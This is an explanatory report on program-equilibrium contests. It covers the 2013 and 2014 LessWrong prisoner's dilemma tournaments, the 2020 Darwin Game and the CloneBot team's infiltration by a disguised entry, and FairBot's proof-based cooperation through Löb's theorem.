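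This may also be how selbram's program came to exploit HonoreDB's. In the real match, selbram's program received HonoreDB's original file, whose first copy didn't match it exactly, and defected. This strict check left selbram's program no chance of mutual cooperation. But when HonoreDB's program simulated selbram's, it presumably supplied one of its own copies, which can reproduce itself perfectly. Selbram's program would then have cooperated, and HonoreDB's would have copied that move in the real match. HonoreDB wasn't sure whether this was deliberate or lucky, but it was probably luck, since selbram had been hoping for partners.

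### Delays, crashes and other differences in conditions

A program that runs its opponent also has to handle an opponent that never finishes. The four longest entries, by selbram, BloodyShrimp, nshepperd and NateBot's author, all ran the opponent in a separate thread so that the main program could stop waiting after a while. Precise timing was difficult, because a thread set to wake after a certain time may wake later. Mennen's own first attempt at a ten-second limit took about 18 seconds to stop an endless loop. The number of threads also grows when simulated programs start their own timers.

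Quinn's entry exploited the time limit by waiting nine seconds before defecting. An opponent could run it once and still finish in time, but would time out if it ran it twice without using a timer. Quinn reasoned that anyone who tested the program this thoroughly would discover it was hostile and defect, so a timeout would lose the opponent a point without lowering Quinn's score.

HonoreDB's program ran each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise acted as a MimicBot. Quinn's program delayed each run by nine seconds, which took HonoreDB's program past the time limit, so HonoreDB's program scored 0 and Quinn's scored 1. Quinn noticed afterwards that the reasoning behind the delay might have been wrong in this case, because HonoreDB's program had cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone. Without the delay,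 it might have cooperated with Quinn's program too, which would have given Quinn 3 points.

Other participants had considered similar tricks. One planned a program that would stall for almost the full ten seconds, until others pointed out that it could never get more than 1 point from an opponent that failed to move. Another thought of looping forever whenever the opponent's code was very short, reasoning that such a short program was probably a stand-in that a longer program was using for a test. This would have failed against the three real CooperateBots that turned out to be in the tournament.

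Quinn's program also checked whether its nine-second delay had taken no time, which could never happen under normal circumstances. Quinn had heard that some entrants might delete the delays from their opponents' code before running it. If the delay took no time, the program could conclude that someone had altered it and was testing it, and could behave differently. No entry deleted delays, so the check had no effect.

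A program that simulates its opponent can guard against such tricks by running the opponent in its own interpreter, which can report a false time and hide other signs of the simulation. One participant was surprised that so few entries did this, but admitted that it would take a lot of programming. It is also easy to get wrong. nshepperd's program was meant to cooperate with opponents that would cooperate if it did, and it tested this by running them with its own substitute for `eval`. The real `eval` can take a namespace, a list of the definitions that the code may use, as a second input. In Mennen's set-up, the namespace had a usable default if a program left it out. The substitute did not work in the same way, so the simulation crashed whenever an opponent called `eval`.

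The program therefore failed against the opponents that ran other programs, which were the ones it was supposed to analyse. With each crash, it scored one point less than it would have by defecting. An earlier version had also required the opponent to defect against DefectBot, and so would have exploited the CooperateBots. The author removed this condition, fearing that it would make programs like the sample entry defect, but regretted the change after seeing three CooperateBots among the entries.

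While investigating the crash, nshepperd realised that `eval` might have allowed a much more drastic trick. Code that an entry ran with `eval` could apparently change the entry's own definitions. A program might, for instance, redefine `if` to force any opponent that ran it to cooperate. Nobody tried this in the contest, though another participant had joked before the deadline about a program that would possess its simulator like a poltergeist.

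### Why one simulation can't identify a random player

If a program runs its opponent once and the opponent cooperates, that result doesn't establish whether the opponent always cooperates in this situation or chose at random.

A random player chooses again in the real match, so a program that runs it once and copies the result may not match its move. With the contest's payoffs, copying a fair-coin player this way earns 1.5 points on average, while always defecting earns 2. Against Margaret Sy's program, which defected 80 per cent of the time, copying earns an average of 1.2 points and always defecting earns 1.4.

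Running the opponent several times helps a program detect random play. In ten runs, a fair coin gives the same result every time only 0.2 per cent of the time, so a program that gets a mixture of C and D can be fairly sure that chance is involved. One participant suggested a weaker rule, under which the program would follow the majority of ten runs but treat the opponent as random if the split was six to four or closer. This would recognise a fair coin about 66 per cent of the time. In another 17 per cent of cases, the coin would come up C at least seven times and the program would cooperate by mistake.

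Repeated simulation brings back the regress. If two programs both run each other ten times, every run can start ten more, and the average total is finite only if each program has a more than 90 per cent chance of stopping without a simulation. A program that cooperates unconditionally that often gives its opponent a reason to defect. To test for randomness this way, a program has to use a simple stand-in that doesn't run anything, though the opponent may treat the stand-in differently. It also has to cope with opponents like Quinn's that take nine seconds per run.

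Searching the opponent's code for the word "random" is quicker but less reliable. The random player by itaibn had complicated code that made it harder to recognise. MimicBots also use random numbers, so a program that defects against every opponent that uses random numbers would lose some of its best potential partners.

### The objection from Rice's theorem

Some participants doubted that a program could reliably analyze an opponent's code at all. Richard Kennaway, a forum member, concluded from Rice's theorem that no analysis of source code can guarantee any interesting information about an opponent, unless the opponent's author wrote it to make the analysis possible. Someone else argued similarly from the halting problem, the fact that no general method can decide whether a program ever finishes.

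One reply is that a program often doesn't need to classify its opponent to treat it correctly. The entrant skepsci described a program that provably cooperates with every CooperateBot and defects against every DefectBot, which Rice's theorem allows. Such a program could run the opponent on any input and copy its move, without establishing what kind of opponent it faces. The theorem does rule out a program that cooperates with CooperateBots and defects against everyone else, because its moves would reveal whether any given opponent was a CooperateBot.

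The contest's time limit also weakens the objection, because anyone can find out what a program does on a particular input within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a successful simulation is a kind of proof of how the program behaves. An entry that has only ten seconds itself may not have time to run the simulation, as happened with HonoreDB's, but the answer is still computable.

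The exception for programs that are easy to analyse matters more in practice, because an author who wants cooperation has a reason to write such a program. One entrant announced that he would search the opponent's code for a prominent condition that gave C if true, and advised the others to put as little code as possible before it. To test this, solipsist wrote a program that seemed to cooperate if 1 equals 1, but first redefined the equality check to always return "false". The entrant replied that his analyser would have noticed the redefinition. But he added that finding the condition was easy compared with working out whether it was true, which was hardly easier than working out what the whole program would return. He had come to prefer solipsist's approach of running the opponent.

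Another participant, Sniffnoy, tried to combine reading the opponent's code with running it. The plan was to transform the code into a program that calculated the probability that Sniffnoy's move could affect the opponent's. A MimicBot with ε = 0.01 would score 99 per cent and a DefectBot would score 0. Sniffnoy's program would cooperate if the result was at least 50 per cent, which makes sense with the contest's payoffs, since a player loses one point by cooperating and gains two if the opponent cooperates. The calculation had to follow both branches of every condition that depended on chance, which became unmanageable when a branch could change a variable that the rest of the program used. Sniffnoy never finished the program, and later decided that it had been measuring the wrong quantity.

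Cooper and colleagues deal with a similar problem. Their programs need to determine whether an opponent's move depends on its private random numbers, which by Rice's theorem no method can decide in general. Instead, the programs check whether the opponent reads those numbers when it runs. This check treats a program that reads a random number and ignores it the same as one that uses it, but its author can avoid this by deleting the unnecessary read.

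## The 2014 contest, in which simulation was supplied and source code hidden

In 2014 the LessWrong user tetronian2 ran a follow-up contest in which eleven programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs could run each other with a ready-made command but could not read each other's code. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place, and in nearly every run of the tournament the last three programs cooperated with each other on every turn. The programs could now also retaliate, which probably explains more of the difference from 2013 than simulation does.

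### The rules

tetronian2 first proposed the contest in *Open thread, July 21-27, 2014*, a general discussion thread that polymathwannabe had started. The proposal promised access to source code. A reader pointed out that the draft software only let programs run each other, and that it couldn't handle a program that ran forever. tetronian2 changed the description to match the software, and later called the hidden code a deliberate choice. Another reader remembered how lucky the 2013 winners had been and advised running the tournament many times.

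The entrants wrote in Haskell, which tetronian2 chose because its type system makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. A match lasted 100 turns, and everyone knew this in advance. The payoffs on each turn, with the first player's points first, were:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two programs that always cooperated therefore got 300 points each, and two that always defected got 100 each. A program had five seconds per turn, half the 2013 limit, but the penalty for running out of time was lighter. According to one entrant, a program that timed out simply defected.

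The programs played a round robin, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played another from scratch. This continued until one program was left or the remaining ones tied. tetronian2 ran this procedure 1,000 times, and the program that came first most often won. James Miller, who entered a DefectBot, had suggested the eliminations. He argued that a program can win a plain round robin by taking points from badly designed opponents, whereas in nature or a market such opponents would not last.

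On each turn, a program received its opponent in runnable form and a list of the moves so far. To run the opponent, it had to supply the same two kinds of input, both of which it could make up. For example, it could test how the opponent would play against a CooperateBot after 50 turns of mutual defection. The inputs had the same form as in a real match, so a simulated program could not use them to detect that the match was imaginary.

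### A fault in the timer

The tournament software had a command to stop simulations that took too long, but the command malfunctioned when one timed simulation contained another.

A participant noticed the problem before the deadline, while testing an entry against the sample programs and a joke program called TrollBot. TrollBot ran its opponent against MirrorBot, a MimicBot without the random chance of stopping, and then did the opposite of what the opponent had done. If the simulation took longer than ten milliseconds, it cooperated. TrollBot scored surprisingly well, partly because it beat a sample program called SmarterMirrorBot by 500 points to 0. Another participant worked out why:

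1. TrollBot set a timer for ten milliseconds and ran SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. SmarterMirrorBot set its own ten-millisecond timer and ran MirrorBot against MirrorBot, which never finishes.
3. TrollBot's timer went off first. This should have stopped SmarterMirrorBot, but the code for the inner timer intercepted the signal and reported that only the inner simulation had run out of time.
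4. SmarterMirrorBot responded to the report by cooperating. TrollBot received this C, although its own time limit had passed, and defected.

In the real match SmarterMirrorBot cooperated on every turn and TrollBot defected on every turn. With a working timer, TrollBot would have cooperated too.

The participant who explained the fault also proposed a fix, but warned that some results would still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events happened first. tetronian2 moved the deadline from 1 to 15 September because an error, apparently this one, had gone uncorrected for two weeks and delayed some entrants.

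### Looking ahead to the last turn

The fixed length of the matches gave the programs a reason to defect near the end. Nobody can punish a defection on turn 100, the last, so two selfish players will both defect on that turn. They then have nothing to lose by defecting on turn 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

Simulation lets a program punish a late defection before it happens. The program gives its opponent an invented history in which both have cooperated for 99 turns, and sees what the opponent does next. This also avoids the endless regress if each program only simulates later turns of the same match, because the chain of simulations has to stop at turn 100.

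After the contest, CheeseBot's author described a simple strategy of this kind. It defects if either player has ever defected. On turn 98 it also simulates the opponent's moves on turns 99 and 100, assuming mutual cooperation until then, and defects if the opponent would defect on either turn or if the simulation takes too long. Otherwise it cooperates. Two copies of this program get 300 points each. An opponent that first defects on turn 98 gets 291 points for the first 97 turns, then 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 298. One that plans to defect only on turn 100 gets at most 294, because the program starts defecting on turn 98. Defecting before turn 98 doesn't help either. The best reply is therefore to cooperate throughout, so two copies are in equilibrium.

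### The eleven entries

Many of the entries were variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move. Three programs never simulated anything. Miller's DefectBot always defected. AnderBot resembled tit-for-tat but sometimes defected at random. SimHatingTitForTat was meant to punish programs that used simulation to exploit it. It defected against any opponent that had departed from tit-for-tat on an earlier turn, without checking for signs of simulation.

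This threat deterred DavidMonRoBot (DMRB) from defecting for 99 turns. DMRB ran SimHatingTitForTat a few turns ahead to see whether defecting would raise its score, and it cooperated as long as defecting would have lost it points later. It defected on turn 100, the last turn, and won the match by 302 points to 297.

DMRB used this approach only on opponents that did not simulate. To identify them, it ran each opponent against a program that used up all the available time, since any opponent that simulated this program would get stuck. It played ordinary tit-for-tat against all other opponents. DMRB's author kept it easy to predict and limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds, so that other programs could simulate it without running out of time.

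VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, or VOFB, was stricter. It defected for the rest of the match once either player had defected. Until then, it simulated how the opponent would respond to cooperation and to defection, and defected if the opponent would not punish defection or if the simulation didn't finish. CheeseBot had several strategies based on simulation and used the first that fitted the situation. SwitchBot played a modified tit-for-tat. Pip was nearly 500 lines long and sorted its opponents into types such as "Extortionist", but its behaviour varied a lot between runs and it did badly.

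TwoFacedTit measured how long its opponent took to move against MirrorBot. If the move took more than ten milliseconds, the opponent was probably simulating, and TwoFacedTit cooperated. Otherwise it played tit-for-tat but defected on the last turn. Its author had read one Haskell tutorial and chosen the best of several variants by running them against each other.

On each turn, SimpleTFTseer ran one simulation to predict its opponent's move on turn 100, and defected unless that move was C. DMRB would have defected on turn 100, because SimpleTFTseer would have had nothing left to simulate by then and DMRB would have classed it as a program that does not simulate. SimpleTFTseer's simulation predicted this on turn 1, so it defected at once, and the two were stuck in mutual defection. Each lost about 200 points as a result, though the defection on turn 100 would have lowered SimpleTFTseer's score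 by only 3. An early punishment deters an opponent only if the opponent or its author takes the punishment into account, and DMRB's author hadn't foreseen this one.

### A match turn by turn

TatForTit was another simulator, and it often defected just before the end. Its match against CheeseBot went like this whenever the two met in the last three:

| Turn | TatForTit | CheeseBot | Score so far |
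|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 97 | C | C | 291–291 |
| 98 | D | C | 296–291 |
| 99 | D | D | 297–292 |
| 100 | D | D | 298–293 |

CheeseBot's author had expected it to predict TatForTit's defection on turn 98 and defect on turn 97, and didn't know why it hadn't. CheeseBot retaliated on the last two turns. TatForTit ended up with two points fewer than if both had cooperated throughout, and CheeseBot with seven fewer.

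TatForTit's match with DMRB was similar, but the first defection came on turn 99 and TatForTit won 300–295. CheeseBot and DMRB cooperated throughout and got 300 each. TatForTit therefore won the three-way round robin with 598 points, ahead of DMRB with 595 and CheeseBot with 593. If it had cooperated with both, all three would have tied on 600. This is an actual case of the conflict described in the first section, in which a program gives up points to win a prize.

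### Who survived in the thousand runs

CheeseBot's author went through the organiser's logs and found that every run followed one of five courses. CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat and SwitchBot always survived the first round robin. The table shows which other programs survived it and what happened next.

| Runs | Also survived the first round robin | Survived the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
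| 963 | TwoFacedTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, VOFB | all three tied |
| 32 | TwoFacedTit, TatForTit | CheeseBot, DMRB, TatForTit | TatForTit won |
| 3 | TwoFacedTit, VOFB, TatForTit | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat, TwoFacedTit | CheeseBot and DMRB tied |
| 1 | VOFB, TatForTit | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat | CheeseBot and DMRB tied |
| 1 | TwoFacedTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat | CheeseBot and DMRB tied |

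CheeseBot and DMRB came first or joint first in 968 runs, VOFB in 963 and TatForTit in 32. AnderBot, DefectBot, Pip and SimpleTFTseer never survived the first round robin. They either defected first or failed to retaliate consistently, and the stronger programs mostly defected against them.

The three usual finalists did well because they cooperated with each other to the end, which gave each of them 600 points in the three-way round robin. They could also gain a few points from opponents that could not punish a late defection. SimHatingTitForTat had the second-highest average score in the first round robin, but it usually dropped out in the second, when losing three points on the last turn of a match could be decisive.

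The organiser thought the similarity of the top three suggested some kind of equilibrium. This may be true of the points in a match, since TatForTit gained nothing by defecting against CheeseBot or DMRB. But it is not true of the prize, because a three-way tie between VOFB, CheeseBot and DMRB became an outright win for TatForTit when it replaced VOFB.

TatForTit had difficulty getting that far. It won all 32 runs in which it survived the first round robin and VOFB did not, but none of the four in which both survived. VOFB defected against it on the first turn and both defected from then on, for a score of 104–99, so each lost about 200 points and both dropped out. When the organiser later ran entries against copies of themselves, these two and six others cooperated throughout.

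Which of the two survived the first round robin depended partly on chance, probably mostly on the random moves of AnderBot and Pip. In one run, VOFB happened to cooperate with Pip for 97 turns. Weak programs therefore still influenced who won, even after dropping out, so the eliminations didn't fully achieve what Miller wanted. Timing may have mattered too. In one run VOFB suddenly defected against TwoFacedTit on turn 43, and in another TwoFacedTit did the same to VOFB on turn 50. TwoFacedTit used no random numbers, so a participant suspected that a simulation had run unusually slowly or quickly.

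A clerical mistake may also have affected the result. The rules allowed one entry per person, but SimpleTFTseer and VOFB were both entered, although their author had asked for VOFB to replace SimpleTFTseer. The author thought entering both had made little difference. But without SimpleTFTseer, only five of the ten remaining programs would have survived the first round robin, and VOFB and TatForTit were usually competing for sixth place. Removing SimpleTFTseer would also have changed the other programs' scores, so it isn't clear whether VOFB would still have got through.

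### What hiding the code changed

The new format removed several technical problems of 2013. A Haskell function can refer to itself by name, so nobody needed to write a quine, and a program could pass itself to its opponent instead of an imperfect copy. Programs could no longer measure the opponent's code, as BloodyShrimp had, or hit the `eval` error that had made nshepperd's program crash. Entrants could still simulate the wrong situation by mistake, as one did by putting two moves in the wrong order in an invented history.

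With source code hidden, programs had much less information about each other. They could not compare texts, look for random numbers in the code or prove anything about it. When a reader asked how to distinguish a CooperateBot from a program that defects once in ten million turns, tetronian2 replied that this was impossible without a huge number of simulations, and that guessing from a few was part of the challenge. Another reader objected that the contest had little to do with program equilibrium, since it ruled out programs like CliqueBot. tetronian2 agreed that the tournament was "horribly misnamed", but thought that groups of cooperating programs were still possible. Their members would have had to recognise each other by their behaviour.

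The results are weak evidence on whether programs cooperate more when they can simulate their opponents than when they can read their source code, because the 2014 programs met for 100 turns instead of one. In a single-turn game, a program that cooperates only with cooperators needs information about its opponent in advance. Over 100 turns, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout without simulation. A program that simulates a tit-for-tat player can safely defect on the last turn, which gains it 2 extra points out of about 300. Against a DefectBot, simulation saves the one point that tit-for-tat loses on the first turn. Simulation would have gained 200 points against a CooperateBot, but nobody entered one.

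DMRB's author had included code to exploit simple programs, expecting the sample programs to take part. Only three entries were simple enough, and the author concluded that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well. This may be too optimistic, since SimHatingTitForTat, which like plain tit-for-tat never simulated, kept losing points on the last turn. But both SimHatingTitForTat and DMRB survived the first round robin in all 1,000 runs, and simulation gave DMRB a five-point advantage in their match.

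## Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

Someone who enters a CliqueBot alone can't expect to meet an exact copy of it, so entrants who want to use code matching have to agree on shared code beforehand. Some participants in the 2013 contest tried to arrange this, but the organiser disallowed it. A LessWrong contest in 2020 encouraged such agreements. Ten people made one, and a member who broke it won the contest.

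### The shared prefix of 2013

Before the 2013 contest, a forum member called ThrustVectoring argued that almost any entry would do better if it first compared the opponent's code with its own. If the first 117 characters matched, the program would cooperate. Otherwise it would run the strategy its author had written. People with quite different strategies could then form a team by starting their programs with the same prefix. ThrustVectoring admitted that members would gain no advantage over each other, only over entrants who left the prefix out.

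One reply was that a member might lose points by joining, because without the prefix its program might have exploited some of the others. Another was that once enough entries carried the prefix, the best entry would be one that carried it and defected anyway. A prefix fixes only the start of a program's text, so if later text can change what the earlier text does, the program can still do anything. The reply's example was a program that redefines "true" as "false", as the language C allows.

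Someone else posted a Scheme template for would-be teammates that largely avoided this problem, and another participant shortened it. The shortened version compared the opponent's entire program with a pattern, in which the number 2 stood for the pattern itself and 0 for any code. The only 0 was in the branch that ran if the comparison failed. Teammates could put their own strategies there, and any two programs that fitted the pattern would still cooperate. The template compared the nested lists that make up a Scheme program, so differences in spacing didn't matter.

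Mennen, the organiser, replied that using the template would count as copying someone else's code and so break the rule of one entry per person. The template's author withdrew it. ThrustVectoring had also defended the rule, arguing that without it the contest would come down to who could submit the most copies.

Participants could still form teams despite the ban on copying. One pointed out that team members could agree to include the number 1415926535 in their programs and cooperate with any program that contained it, while writing the rest of their code independently. But a program that contains the number won't necessarily cooperate.

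### What an infiltrator gains

Suppose that a team of *k* programs share a prefix and cooperate with every program that has it, and that the other *n* programs in a round robin are DefectBots. With the first section's payoffs, each member of the team earns 2 points from each of the other members and nothing from the DefectBots, for a total of 2(*k* − 1). The DefectBots earn 0. A member's total doesn't depend on *n*, so a small team does well even in a large field of defectors.

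Now one more entrant arrives. The table gives the scores in general and, in brackets, for a team of eight.

| What the new entrant does | Its score | Each original member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Submits another DefectBot | 0 (0) | 2(*k* − 1) (14) |
| Joins honestly | 2*k* (16) | 2*k* (16) |
| Carries the prefix and always defects | 3*k* (24) | 2*k* − 3 (13) |

The infiltrator gains one point per member compared with joining honestly, and each member loses three. With *m* such infiltrators, each member's total is 2(*k* − 1) − *m*. A team of eight facing 13 infiltrators would therefore still outscore the DefectBots, but each member would get 1 point and each infiltrator 24. Unlike an exact copy, a shared prefix is not an equilibrium, because a player can change its program's behaviour and still pass the check.

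An infiltrator can also win without taking points from the team. Suppose that ten MimicBots replace the DefectBots. The eight members defect against the MimicBots, which lack the prefix, and the MimicBots defect in return. If the infiltrator cooperates with everyone, it gets 16 points from the members and 20 from the MimicBots, 36 in total. Each member gets 16, and each MimicBot gets 20 (ignoring its small chance of cooperating without a simulation). The infiltrator gets the 20 points that each member gives up by refusing to cooperate with outsiders.

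### The rules of the Darwin Game

The 2020 contest revived a game that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had played in a college class and described in 2017. There, a group of players agreed to open each match with the moves 2, 0, 2. Programs that recognised the signal would cooperate with each other and play aggressively against everyone else. Three members sent the signal but cooperated with outsiders too. After one round their populations had risen from 100 copies to about 130, while the loyal members had about 98.

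The forum member lsusr announced the new version in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Each entry started with 100 copies in a pool, and the software paired copies at random for matches of at least 100 turns. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned as many points as the number it chose. Otherwise, both earned nothing. An entry's share of all the points in a round became its share of the pool in the next, so successful programs gradually replaced the others.

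This is a bargaining game and not a prisoner's dilemma, as one reader pointed out. lsusr replied that people simply knew the prisoner's dilemma better. Serious players mostly used only two of the moves:

| | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First player: 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| First player: 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Playing 3 doesn't dominate playing 2, because the best reply to an opponent who always plays 3 is to play 2. Two programs do best together by taking turns to play 3, which gives each an average of 2.5 points per turn. They have to settle which one plays 3 first, and identical programs can't do that without random numbers, since they always make the same move.

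When copies of the same entry met, the software automatically gave each one 2.5 points per turn. lsusr had offered to write programs for people who couldn't, and did not want to code a way for each of those programs to recognize its copies. Players could also write their own programs in Python or Hy, a Lisp dialect that runs on Python. A program could request its opponent's source code and run it, but lsusr would disqualify any entry that crashed or slowed the game down too much. Different people were welcome to coordinate if their forum accounts were older than the announcement, but it was cheating for one person to coordinate several entries of their own.

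### CloneBot

Vanilla_cabs, another forum member, thought the class's team had failed because it had no way to enforce the agreement. With access to source code, members could check each other's programs instead of relying on a signal. Vanilla_cabs wrote a shared program called CloneBot and invited others to submit it, on condition that at least six people joined.

Two CloneBots took turns playing 2 and 3. After round 10, the clones became gradually more aggressive towards outsiders. Every member could add their own code, the payload, which was supposed to run only from round 90, when the outsiders would probably have died out and the members would fight for first place. Vanilla_cabs proposed a rule that used the payloads' lengths to decide who started with 3, so that neither program had to spend a turn on a signal. The program with the shorter payload started with 3 if the difference in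 length and the round number were both odd or both even. Otherwise, the other program did.

Vanilla_cabs kept the code from non-members, partly so that opponents couldn't prepare for it. But anyone could see it by pledging to join, and at least three of the ten who pledged were thinking of exploiting the team. One of them, Multicore, had planned to work from the public code without contacting the team, and joined when it became clear that the code wouldn't be published.

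Vanilla_cabs deliberately left a hole in an early version of CloneBot. A member could add a second definition of one of the shared functions after the payload, and Python would use that one instead of the first. People had seen much the same weakness in the shared prefix in 2013. Of the three members who saw this version, Lanrian reported the hole, while Taleuntum and philh said nothing and planned to exploit it. Vanilla_cabs used their responses to decide whom to trust with looking for subtler faults.

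After Vanilla_cabs closed the hole, philh tried to get a new one added, but the only result was permission to include the harmless line `foo = 'bar'`. lsusr then mistakenly said that including the line would lead to disqualification. philh kept quiet, hoping that another member would include it. A member called simon did, but lsusr corrected the ruling and let simon's entry stand.

### How Multicore passed the check

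The final check required all the text before the payload to match the checking program's own, after tabs and line endings were cleaned up. It also required every line of the payload to begin with at least eight spaces. Python uses indentation to decide which function a line belongs to, so the indentation rule was meant to confine the payload to a function that the shared code called only after round 90.

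Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way around this, including a night reading the source code of the part of Python that splits programs into symbols. The solution depended on an obscure character called the group separator. The function that CloneBot used to split text into lines treats this character as the end of a line, but Python doesn't when it runs a program. The trick worked as follows:

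1. Multicore took the shared code and found the first comment in the function that chooses a move.
2. From there to the payload, Multicore replaced every line ending with a group separator.
3. The clones' check turned the group separators back into line endings, found the expected text and accepted the program as a clone.
4. When Python ran the program, it treated all of this text as one long comment and skipped it. The function that chose the moves therefore ran Multicore's own code from the first round.

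Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot was named for mimicking a clone and was not a MimicBot in this report's sense. It took turns with the clones as agreed but played its own strategy against outsiders. This made it the second kind of infiltrator described above, which profits from cooperating with both sides.

The check failed because CloneBot and Python divided the same characters into lines differently. An exact comparison of the two files would have found the group separators, but CloneBot could not use one because members needed different payloads and might have written their files on computers that mark line endings differently. One member had suggested that the entire payload should fit on one line, but Vanilla_cabs feared that some members would then submit programs that didn't work. Others suggested afterwards that the check could have compared the shared part more strictly while still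 using lines for the payload.

### Tricks outside the team

Measure, a participant who stayed out of the team, called it a bad equilibrium because everyone might be better off without it, but if it existed, each person would do better to join. Measure also asked the members how surprised they would be if somebody got past the check.

Measure's own program, MeasureBot, attacked AbstractSpyTreeBot, a program by Zack M. Davis that simulated its opponents to predict their moves. According to lsusr's account of an unofficial run in *The Darwin Game* (2020), when AbstractSpyTreeBot simulated MeasureBot, MeasureBot's code searched the running software for the program that was simulating it. It then replaced that program's method for choosing moves with one that always returned 0, leaving up to five points per turn for MeasureBot. In 2013 nshepperd had realised that something like this might be possible,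 but nobody had tried it. The attack can have added only a little to MeasureBot's score, because AbstractSpyTreeBot was one of 54 entries.

Fear of such attacks also affected other entries. Taleuntum lied to the team about having submitted a program that would crash simulators. Lanrian said afterwards that they might have entered a simulator if not for this claim. Multicore's program did simulate opponents, but only those with at most two opening brackets in their code, which left little room for malicious commands.

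Multicore had also persuaded two people who had no time to write entries to submit helpers called PasswordBots. These played 3 on the first two turns, then switched to 2 for the rest of the match if the opponent had played 2 both times. Multicore's program could discover this by simulating different sequences of moves, after which it earned 3 points per turn and the helper earned 2. The helpers turned out to be the only programs that it classified as safe enough to run. A reader noted that the helpers could instead have looked for a password in Multicore's code and played 0, which would have let Multicore earn 5 points per turn. In 2013 somebody had predicted that a team aiming for first place would have its members sacrifice their own scores to raise one member's.

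### Who won, and how much the infiltration mattered

Eight of the ten people who had pledged submitted honest clones, one submitted nothing, and Multicore submitted the infiltrator. lsusr reported the official result in the concluding post of *The Darwin Game* (2020), after two earlier runs with faulty software. MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, but EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it by round 40 and was the only program left by round 1208. The honest clones died out before round 90, so their payloads never ran.

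Vanilla_cabs thought the team had probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory. This is plausible, since the clones reliably cooperated with EarlyBirdMimicBot while putting pressure on its other rivals. But EarlyBirdMimicBot also benefited from accepting 2 points in the early rounds from opponents that insisted on 3, which Multicore considered an important part of its lead in the unofficial run. Its PasswordBots gave it some extra points at the start too. An early lead was especially valuable because the more of the pool an entry occupied, the more often it met itself and automatically got 2.5 points.

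Multicore wondered who would have won without EarlyBirdMimicBot, but lsusr's official run doesn't show this. The team won one of the faulty runs, so it was not bound to lose under every version of the software. MeasureBot's early lead shows at least that a program could do well without passing as a clone.

### Recognising text and recognising behaviour

The runner-up, a CooperateBot by a forum member called Insub, ignored its opponent's code. It started with 2. Whenever the last two numbers added up to 5, it played the opponent's previous number, so that the two programs swapped roles every turn. Otherwise, it chose at random between the larger of the two numbers and 5 minus that number, until the programs' numbers added up to 5. It could cooperate with any program that also took turns. CloneBot could coordinate with another clone from the first turn, but its check could not predict how a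 program with different text would play.

In 2013 one participant suggested comparing programs while ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour, such as variable names. No method can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, so such a comparison would still reject some suitable partners. It could also accept unsuitable ones if it ignored a difference that does affect behaviour. The clones' check mistakenly treated a group separator as an ordinary line ending, so it accepted a program that behaved entirely differently.

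Another participant in 2013 proposed a test of which kind of recognition an opponent used. A program would make two disguised versions of the opponent, with different text but the same behaviour, and run them against each other. If they defected, the opponent probably cooperated only with programs that looked like itself. The participant conceded that an opponent could pass this test by using a more elaborate handshake that survived the disguise. Cooperation between the two versions would therefore not show that the opponent would cooperate with other programs.

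## Programs that search for proofs about their opponents

A program that compares source code rejects good partners that are written differently, and one that simulates its opponent can run forever. In theory, a program can avoid both problems by cooperating only if it can prove something about its opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues worked out this approach in April 2013 at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley. They described the programs in modal logic, which can express notions such as necessity and provability, so they called a match between them "modal combat". Modal combat had no entrants or prizes. The players are formulas, and a short calculation gives the result of each match.

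### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot is the simplest of these programs. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, introduced it on LessWrong in 2010. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Slepnev's version stopped searching at some large proof length, but Barasz and colleagues mostly worked without a limit because this simplifies the mathematics.

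The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers, so PA can express a claim such as "this program returns C when it receives that program". They write □ ("box") for "PA proves that". If X is the opponent, FairBot's definition is

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C],

where ↔ means "if and only if". FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves is true, since it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates too.

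It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides the matter. If PA proves the statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA also proves φ itself. Applied to two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

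1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. By the definition of FairBot, B is true if PA proves A, and A is true if PA proves B.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately, so by step 2 both are true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only the definitions and elementary facts about proofs, so PA can prove their conclusion: if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.
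5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". There is therefore a proof for each FairBot to find, and both cooperate.

The same argument doesn't work for defection. A FairBot defects if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They can even use different axioms, including some that contradict each other. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 2 points against an unexploitable program, and each FairBot already gets 2. The same is true of any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other, so their programmers don't have to agree on source code beforehand, as CliqueBot programmers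 do.

### Working out a match world by world

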